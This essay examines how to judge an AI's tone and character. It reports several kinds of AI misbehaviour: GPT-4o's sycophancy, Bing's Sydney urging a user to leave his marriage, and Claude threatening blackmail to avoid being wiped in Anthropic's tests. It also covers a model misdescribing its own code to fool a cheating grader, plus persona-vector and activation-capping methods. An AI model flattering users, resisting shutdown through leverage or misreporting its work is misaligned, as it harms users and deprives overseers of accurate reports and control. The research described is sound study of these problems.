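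The psychologist Teresa Amabile took nearly the opposite approach in the 1980s, with a method called the Consensual Assessment Technique. As Lamb and colleagues describe it, people with similar experience all make the same kind of thing, such as a collage. Experts in the field then rate how creative each one is, working alone and using the whole scale. They receive no definition or list of criteria. If their ratings agree, the researchers accept the result.

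The method assumes that experts can recognise creativity without being able to define it, much as Fowler can't always say why a post seems machine-written. The judges should work separately, because a panel that talks may adopt the view of its most confident member. In practice, experts agree well with one another.

Beginners agree with each other less than experts do, and their ratings often correlate only weakly with experts' ratings. Lamb and colleagues mention one case in which the correlation was negative. They advise against pooling the two groups because the average may not represent either group's opinion.

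Agreement shows that ratings are reliable, but not that they are valid. Five copy-editors could agree that a condolence letter is clumsy, and the widow who received it could still think it the kindest of the week. Editors are experts on prose, but bereaved people may be better judges of how such a letter feels to receive, even without professional training. Lamb and colleagues make a similar allowance for entertainment, where it can make sense to ask the intended audience even if they are not experts.

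The instruction to use the whole scale spreads the ratings out, which helps to rank the works, but it also means that the best of twenty dreary letters will get a high score. An evaluator who wants to know whether any of them is good enough to send needs a fixed standard, as in SPECS.

### Stories, and one author's books

For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity in a story and had ten expert creative writers apply them to 48 stories by professionals and language models. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories. When the researchers had models apply the tests, no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. Those models are now long out of date, and newer ones may write and judge better.

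The results changed a year later, partly because of how the researchers trained a model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), another study that Chakrabarty led, compared writers with a master of fine arts (MFA) degree to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and the models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers judged the excerpts in pairs, without knowing who had written them, on quality and faithfulness to the author's style. Twenty-eight of the readers had MFA training, and the others were college-educated members of the general public.

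When the models had only a prompt, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on each author's books, training it further on those books alone. After that, both groups preferred the model's excerpts, general readers by a wider margin than MFA readers on both style and quality. Detection software flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

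The trained readers evidently disliked the models' usual manner more than anything inherent in machine writing, since further training of the models changed their verdict. This fits the evidence that a model's manner comes largely from its later training. It also suggests that expert judges can be more sensitive than general readers to that manner when it is present, although experts who spend their lives with literary novels may simply prefer that kind of prose.

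The study doesn't test the authenticity argument, because readers didn't know which excerpts came from a machine. If they learned that a moving passage about a mother's death came from a program trained on a novelist's books, they might think less of it or feel that the novelist was its real author.

Scoring high for faithfulness is also far from being creative in Ritchie's sense. The author's books are the fine-tuned model's inspiring set, and the excerpts succeed by staying close to those books without copying word for word. Colton would probably call the excerpts skilful pastiche. Readers liked them anyway, so preference and originality need separate measurements.

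### From creativity to tone

Fine-tuning a model on the work of a warm and humane novelist might make its prose warm and humane, but it would not make the model more truthful. Researchers who want to judge tone can name its parts and state a standard for each, as computational creativity research does for creativity, but they can't use the creativity score itself because they care about different qualities.

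Honest writing often scores badly on originality. "I don't know" is not an inventive sentence, and "I'm so sorry" is a typical opening for a condolence letter. A scam email that invents a stranded nephew and a lost passport may be far more creative than either. Lamb and colleagues discuss research on such "malevolent creativity", which means finding new and effective ways to do harm. Jordanous's 14 components of creativity don't include honesty or care for the reader. The closest to care is "intention and emotional involvement", which concerns the creator's investment in the work.

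The catalogue of faults that professional writers mark in model prose has a similar limit, because removing a cliché from a false promise does not make the promise true.

Judging only the finished text is a bigger problem for tone than it was for poems. Suppose a chatbot writes to a customer, "I've checked with the depot, and your parcel will arrive on Thursday." Judges can rate the sentence as clear, polite and suitably brief, but they can't see whether the chatbot contacted the depot, so they would have to give the same marks to a chatbot that checked and one that didn't.

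Ritchie left process out because people can't inspect one another's minds. A developer can inspect a chatbot's process, though, because the system can record which messages the chatbot sent before it replied. If the record contains no message to the depot, the chatbot invented the check, even if the sentence sounds pleasant.

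## Unease and charm as evidence about a model's character

A system's records can show that a chatbot never contacted the depot, but they don't show whether it flattered the user. A developer may depend on somebody noticing that the tone is wrong to catch that kind of fault. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed that a model's tone was wrong, but the company released it anyway.

### The GPT-4o update

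The model was a new version of GPT-4o for ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the fault to a focus on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

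OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

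A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into a café, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
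- Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gave no weights in either account. But flattery can score higher without anyone rewarding it on purpose. The signal seemed worth adding because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model prepared tests of chat, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

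OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company therefore had to choose between a few people's impressions, or "vibe checks", and good results from automated and A/B tests. It went with the test results, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) considered it the biggest mistake of the episode.

The testers' unease was a vague sign of a real fault. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. That change may have been a symptom of the sycophancy or a separate irritation that appeared at the same time.

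OpenAI also did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had found all of them slightly off, the company would have learned very little from their unease about this one.

They did have an advantage over the users in the A/B test. They knew the Model Spec well and had talked to many earlier models, so they could compare the update with a familiar pattern. Under the deviation account, such people should be the first to sense a departure. A user who sees one supportive answer has less reason to find it odd.

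OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities. One of the personalities it later offered was "Nerdy", and the reward used to train it taught the model to mention goblins.

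### Good ratings for bad advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports the A/B result. It found that people who were in the wrong gave higher ratings to advice that took their side. The same researcher led this study and the HumT work.

The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models approve of what users say they have done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was at fault. The models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases. They also approved of 47% of the actions in a set of harmful statements, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The forum's approval rate was zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts, but a model that sides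 with half of these writers is still far more lenient than the forum.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the approving replies changed participants' average answers, compared with the disapproving ones.

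| | Imagined quarrel, reply's style varied | Imagined quarrel, reply's supposed author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

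Yet participants rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A rating taken at the end of a chat can't measure what happens afterward, when the user may not apologize and the harm falls partly on someone who wasn't in the conversation.

Such a model can be persuasive without a gushing tone. In the first experiment, some participants read replies in a warm, human-like style and others read neutral, machine-like ones. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Distrusting enthusiasm would therefore not protect a reader from a dry reply that takes their side. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it more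 highly than those who thought an AI had written it, but the label did not change how much the reply influenced people's judgement.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The study therefore compared replies that backed the participant with replies that criticised them. It does not show whether people would prefer flattery to a reply that sympathised first and then explained the other person's side. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so none could compare the two, unlike OpenAI's testers, who could compare the update with earlier models.

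### Teaching models to sound warm

A pleasant tone can also come with factual mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly and then tested their factual accuracy. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o and four smaller ones with published weights.

The training data came from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

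Warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average across models and tests was 7.4. The gap was wider when the user's message contained something personal or mistaken:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
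|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the researchers' illustrations, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere. The warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. Other mistakes are harder to spot. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study of the same title, gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response", which sounds friendly and curious but could get someone killed.

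Several checks support warmth as the cause of the higher error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and free of emotion. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on rewritten replies does not by itself make a model less accurate. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

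The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. They compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes weakened a correction while making it kinder, the models may have learned to be vague from those examples, and better examples might avoid the problem.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into giving harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakening on a standard set of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang then rewrote users' messages in the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. Training on these conversations reduced this vulnerability in tests on four models. A model that has seen warmth only in friendly exchanges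 may learn that warmth means going along with people, and examples of friendly firmness could teach it otherwise.

The errors would be easy to miss in ordinary testing, because four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests and on people's ratings of tone could conclude that the model had become warmer without becoming less accurate.

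The two studies' findings on warmth are compatible because the studies changed different things. Cheng and colleagues, who found that a warm style made little difference, varied the wording of a reply whose advice was already fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model that generates the advice. Warm wording need not mislead a reader, but training a model to be warm can change its answers as well as its wording.

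### Bing's outbursts

Users didn't need expertise to notice that the tone of Microsoft's Bing chatbot was wrong. Within days of its release to early users in February 2023, they were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In the best-known conversation, which lasted about two hours, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his marriage.

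People disagreed about the cause. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied users' tone. The company limited conversations to five exchanges. Roose, who had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", wondered whether such questions had prompted the strange answers, or whether the model was imitating science fiction about machines that seduce people. Some outside commentators suspected that Microsoft had given the chatbot less preference training than OpenAI had given ChatGPT.

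These explanations have different implications for the model's character. If Sydney was a performance prompted by unusual questions, someone asking for train times would probably never see it. If training had left the model without a settled character, the same instability might appear in other settings, including ones where it was harder to notice. Readers could tell that the chatbot was behaving in a way no search company would want, but they could not infer the cause from their unease, because the transcripts were equally disturbing under either explanation. Outsiders also had no access to the model.

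### Measuring a trait inside the model

Researchers with access to a model can check an impression of its character without relying on anyone's reaction to the text. They can examine its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Some traits correspond to a direction in these numbers. For example, shifting the activations one way makes the model's answers more sycophantic, and shifting them the other way makes the answers less sycophantic.

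Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding such directions in 2025 and called them persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From the description, a program produces instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both, and the researchers average its activations over each group of answers. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

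v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose sycophantic answers average (4, 3) and candid ones average (1, −1). The vector v is then (3, 4), and its length is 5. To score a new answer, researchers project its activation onto v, which means multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results and dividing by the length of v:

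- Typical candid answer: (3·1 + 4·(−1)) / 5 = −0.2
- Typical sycophantic answer: (3·4 + 4·3) / 5 = 4.8
- New answer with activation (3, 1): (3·3 + 4·1) / 5 = 2.6

The new answer is a little over halfway from candid to sycophantic. Researchers can also add a multiple of v to the activations as the model writes, which strengthens the trait, or subtract it, which weakens it. This is called steering, and it tests whether the direction influences behaviour or is only correlated with it.

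A developer whose testers found an update slightly off could give the old and new models the same questions and compare how their answers score on the sycophancy vector. A clear rise would support the testers without relying on the users who liked the flattery. But somebody would first have to suspect sycophancy, and OpenAI's testers had not named it. The vector also captures any other differences between the sycophantic and candid answers used to build it. If the sycophantic answers were more cheerful, a cheerful but candid answer would score too high, so the developer should include some answers of that kind as a check.

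### The Assistant Axis

A vaguer impression, that the model no longer sounds like itself, calls for a broader measure. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that runs from a model's usual character, the helpful "Assistant", to all the other characters it can play. They studied three models with published weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and computed the axis as follows:

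1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five sets of instructions for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every set of instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another model judged how fully each answer played its role. The researchers dropped the answers that didn't, and averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for each role.
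4. They averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions, and subtracted the average of the vectors for fully played roles.

The result is the Assistant Axis. The researchers also looked separately for the line along which the roles differ most. In all three models, this line ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the ordinary Assistant near the consultants' end. It pointed in much the same direction as the Assistant Axis, so the main way these models' characters differ seems to be in how much they resemble the Assistant.

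Steering a model away from the Assistant changes its tone. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With more, it said, "I pray to the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also became theatrical under strong steering and wrote mystical, poetic prose. Many readers would probably find such answers eerie, although the researchers did not survey any. Even the milder steering often made Qwen invent a human life, and some users object to that kind of claim when a chatbot offers sympathy.

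The axis partly exists before a model is trained as an assistant. When the researchers used it to steer models trained only to continue text, the models' self-descriptions more often included supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Later training seems to build the Assistant from helpful human characters that the model learned from its earlier training text.

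### How conversations move a model

Models can also leave their usual character without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, asks whether the Assistant has "wandered off stage" at such times.

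The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. This fits the suggestion that Roose's questions helped bring out Sydney, but doesn't prove it, because Bing ran on a different model and nobody has published its activations from that conversation.

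The drifting models often wrote tenderly. In one conversation, a simulated user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen, then said they would never talk to anyone else. Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage them to see other people. An outsider may find that line chilling, but a lonely person might find it very kind. The measurement inside the model is useful here because the user has no wish to complain.

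The link between drift and harm is moderate. When Qwen played a role in its first answer and then received a harmful request, it complied more often the further that first answer was from the Assistant. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, which means distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in how often Qwen complied. The role itself also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant. Distance can also be what the user wants, since asking for a story in a rougher, more ironic voice moves the model away from the Assistant too.

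To test whether drift causes harm, Lu and colleagues prevented it. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for how Assistant-like the activations can be:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum in the formula is 0 and h doesn't change. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the projection to 5.

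The researchers applied the cap to Qwen and Llama and gave them prompts that assigned a role to draw out harmful answers. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the isolated user, the capped Qwen was still supportive but gently suggested contact with other people, so the drift was at least part of the cause.

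The axis measures distance from the model's usual character, so it can miss flaws that are part of that character. If a developer trains the usual character to flatter people, flattery will be at the Assistant's end of the axis. The axis might have picked up Sydney, but one computed from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would probably have missed its sycophancy. A persona vector for sycophancy would suit that case better. The three models were also far from the most capable of their time, and the researchers recommend repeating the conversations with real people.

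### Good manners in a chat, blackmail at work

Even if a reader is right about a model's character in conversation, the model may behave differently when it has a job to do. Anthropic found this with Claude 4, a family of models it released in 2025. In one test, a fictional scenario, the model works for an organization and reads the organization's email. It learns that Kyle, an engineer, is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair.

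*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of chats with a user, without tools such as email access. The paper suggests that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the fiction in its training data. Claude's considerate tone gave a customer good evidence of how it would behave in conversation, but very little evidence of what it would do with the company's email.

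To reduce misconduct in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and resists it. The average rate of misconduct across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

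A very different set of examples did as well with a small fraction of the data. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice in an ordinary chat, with no tools and no incentive of its own to misbehave. Training on this advice also improved the model's results in a broader automated assessment of conduct. So character can carry over from conversation to action, and Kutasov and colleagues think this works best when training teaches reasons as well as correct behaviour.

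A good test result can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero, but Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. Someone who knew only the blackmail results would have thought the two models equally trustworthy.

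Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. After training on documents about Claude's constitution, models still gave somewhat different answers to the questions "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The researchers conclude that the model had not fully adopted the character.

The researchers used fictional scenarios and mostly smaller models, and they cannot fully explain why some methods carry over better than others. They also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own, although the model did very well on most of the tests.

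A tactful reply to the bereaved woman is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle her father's bank accounts. A model that learned tact from examples of condolence and one that learned to consider people's interests could send her identical replies. To tell them apart, a tester would have to give each model simulated access to the accounts and a reason to misuse it.

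## Building a test of tone from readers' judgements

Giving a model simulated access to somebody's bank accounts takes work, and a developer can't build a simulation like that for every kind of request. Asking people whether a reply feels off is much quicker. The feeling is useful if it occurs more often when something is wrong than when nothing is, and a developer can measure the difference.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies have a real fault of tone, such as flattery or a false claim to share a user's grief. A reader flags 60% of the faulty replies and 20% of the others.

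| | Faulty replies | Sound replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |

Only 60 of the 240 flagged replies (25%) are faulty, because there are nine times as many sound replies as faulty ones, even though the reader is three times as likely to flag a faulty one. The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. If the reader doesn't flag a reply, the chance falls to about 5%.

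More readers help if they judge independently. With 100 faulty replies in 1,000, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. Each reader flags 60% of the faulty replies and 20% of the others, so each flag triples the odds. Three flags raise them to 27 to 9, or a 75% chance of a fault. But all three readers would flag only about 29 of the 1,000 replies, including 22 of the 100 faulty ones, so a developer who acted only on unanimous flags would miss most of the faults.

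Three flags are weaker evidence of a fault when the readers share a bias. Suppose one sound reply in 20 contains a stock phrase that all three readers always flag, and they flag fewer of the other sound replies, so that each still flags 20% of sound replies overall. Three flags would then mean only a 31% chance of a fault, even if the readers still judged the faulty replies independently. A fourth reader who shares the dislike would add little, so it would be more useful to add someone who has never noticed the phrase.

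### Sensitivity and the threshold for flagging

A reader's flags depend on how well they can tell faulty replies from sound ones and on how much unease they need before they speak up. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Sensitivity is d′, the same measure that shows whether readers can tell machine-written text from human text. H is now the share of faulty replies that the reader flags, and F is the share of sound ones:

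d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.6) − z(0.2) = 0.253 + 0.842 ≈ 1.1

The theory assumes that each reply causes some amount of unease. The amounts for sound replies form a bell curve, and those for faulty replies form another of the same width, with its peak at a higher level of unease. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 1.1, the curves overlap a good deal, so some sound replies bother the reader more than some faulty ones do.

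The reader flags a reply when the unease passes a threshold, c:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A threshold of 0 is midway between the peaks, and a reader with a higher threshold needs to feel more unease before flagging. All the readers in this table have a d′ of 1.1.

| Reader | Faulty replies flagged | Sound replies flagged | c | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 29% | 5% | 1.10 | 39% |
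| The reader in the example | 60% | 20% | 0.29 | 25% |
| Quick to flag | 80% | 40% | −0.29 | 18% |

The cautious reader's flags are right most often, but this reader is no better than the others at noticing faults and misses 71 of the 100. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless check. If missing a fault is as bad as making three needless checks, the cautious reader does best of the three. If it is as bad as six, the reader in the example does best, and if it is as bad as twelve, the reader who is quick to flag does best.

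Both numbers require a false alarm rate, which OpenAI did not give for the testers who found its GPT-4o update slightly off.

### One reply, ten readers

To measure these rates, a developer needs a set procedure. Take an energy company whose customer writes, "My husband died in March and you're still sending bills in his name." Its chatbot replies:

> I'm so sorry for your loss. I've personally made sure that the account is now in your name, so you won't have to worry about this again. Have a wonderful day!

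The company writes down what counts as a fault before anyone reads the text, as the SPECS procedure requires evaluators to define creativity before they test for it. The list might include false claims, flattery and cheerfulness that ignores what the customer has just said.

The company then hides the source, because readers judge a text differently when they think a machine wrote it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the judges never learned which excerpts came from a model, and no expert judged their own work. Removing the name may not be enough. When experts scored research ideas for *InsightPro* (2026), the researchers removed system names and internal links but kept each idea's original format, which might have revealed which system produced it. The energy company therefore shows its readers the customer's message and the reply as plain text, with no logo.

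The readers also need other texts for comparison. Some should be replies that the company's own staff wrote to similar messages. If readers object to "Have a wonderful day!" just as often when an employee wrote it, the problem isn't peculiar to the model. Other replies should contain known faults. If readers see 20 replies with planted faults and 80 that staff have checked and found sound, flagging 12 of the first group and 16 of the second would give the rates of 60% and 20% in the example. A flag is right 43% of the time in this set, compared with 25% in ordinary use, because faults are twice as common here. The planted faults may also be cruder than real ones, which would make readers look more sensitive than they are.

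Ten readers rate each reply from 1 to 7 for eeriness, sincerity, fit to the situation and quality of writing, and say whether they would flag it. Four flag the reply to the widow. On average it gets 5.8 for quality and 1.9 for eeriness, but 3.1 for fit. Their complaint has little to do with eeriness, and a single rating for tone would have hidden that. Even with separate scales, though, readers may not judge each quality separately. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), paid crowd workers rated summaries on four criteria and gave 4 most often on every one, while the experts' most common score changed with the criterion.

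Each reader who flags the reply marks the words that caused the flag and gives a reason. Three mark "Have a wonderful day!" as heartless, and one marks "personally" as scripted. The readers then learn that a chatbot wrote the reply, and rate its sincerity again. Five more now mark "personally", because they don't think software can do anything personally. Hiding the source protects the first ratings from prejudice, but it also keeps readers from judging claims whose truth depends on who wrote them. The company therefore needs both sets of ratings and should keep them separate.

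### Agreement and the chatbot's records

Next, the company measures how far its readers agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when most replies are sound, since two readers who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of replies on which two readers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two independent readers with the rates in the example agree on 66.4% of replies and would agree on 63.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.08. Even so, if three such readers all flag a reply, the chance that it has a fault rises from 10% to 75%.

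If the readers all dislike the stock phrase, their judgements become more reliable but less valid. Kappa rises to 0.25, but the chance that three flags indicate a fault falls from 75% to 31%.

The company should also check that different people sort the readers' reasons in the same way. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots with adjustable personalities, two researchers independently sorted users' comments by theme. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for comments on particular traits and 0.71 for comments on the overall experience. After they clarified the definitions, the first rose to 0.82 but the second fell to 0.61.

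Finally, someone compares the flags with evidence from outside the text. The chatbot's log shows that it sent a request to the billing department, but the account is still in the husband's name. The chatbot's statement "The account is now in your name" is therefore false, and none of the ten readers marked it. If the company scores whole replies, the readers' flags count as correct because the reply has a serious fault, even though the passages they marked show that they found a different problem. The company should also check a random sample of replies that nobody flagged, or it won't know how many faults its readers miss.

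A persuasive text can mislead the person checking it, too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts. An automated grader had marked some attempts as cheating, but the model's account of its work made the grader look mistaken. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

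The company still has to decide whether such a reply passes. The research organisation Epoch AI marks models' work by the standards it applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. They call that a failure because a person would have had to correct or redo every task. Similarly, the reply to the widow is polite, brief and well written, so it would do well on an average of several scores, but the company can't send it.

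### Disagreement that isn't noise

Six of the ten readers didn't flag the reply at first. Some may have been careless, but others may think "Have a wonderful day!" is how a company signs off. Averaging the ratings helps with carelessness, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, but it also hides real differences in taste. If half the readers give a reply 6 for fit and the other half give it 2, the average is 4, a rating that no reader gave.

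Jayasiriwardene and colleagues offer some evidence that people want different things from a chatbot. Sixty people talked to one that ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and set its personality with eight sliders, such as "engagement", "vibrancy" and "subservience". Each person used it to talk through stress before a deadline, make sense of a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and plan how to lead a difficult team. They could move one slider after each exchange. The researchers then used statistics to group similar settings.

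In the task about stress, 28 people ended with a lively, engaged personality that scored high on five of the eight qualities. Another 23 ended with a calm one that scored high only on "serviceability", or helpfulness. The second group might well find a reply written to please the first too much. Preferences also changed with the task. The most popular personality for the nightmare was thoughtful and helpful, while being helpful and decent mattered most for the team problem. Several people called the chatbot a friend, but some valued its respectful manner and others said a rougher, more honest style would be more like how a friend talks.

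Participants chose settings they liked and did not look for faults, so the study can't show that they would have flagged one another's favourite replies. The sliders may also have led people to make changes they wouldn't otherwise have asked for. Each kind of support had only one scenario, so differences between tasks could come from the particular stories. The researchers recruited an ethnically mixed group but mainly compared tasks, so the study provides little evidence about culture. Culture could easily matter. For instance, a reader who expects formality from a company might think it rude for a chatbot to use a widow's first name.

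A developer can tell differences in taste from noise by showing the same readers some of the replies again a few weeks later. Careless readers will often change their answers, while those with a settled taste will mostly repeat them. If readers consistently disagree, and the disagreement depends on the task or their background, the developer should report the groups separately and perhaps let users choose. Taste can't settle questions of fact, so the claim that the account is in the widow's name is false even if all ten readers find it reassuring.

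### Asking a model to judge

A small group of people can't read a million replies, so developers often use a model as a judge. They show it two texts and ask which is better, or ask it to score one text against a list of criteria.

Some recent comparisons of model and human judges are encouraging. For *InsightPro*, three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Weaker models had correlations as low as 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts with advanced degrees compared pairs of research reports. A model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but there were only ten pairs.

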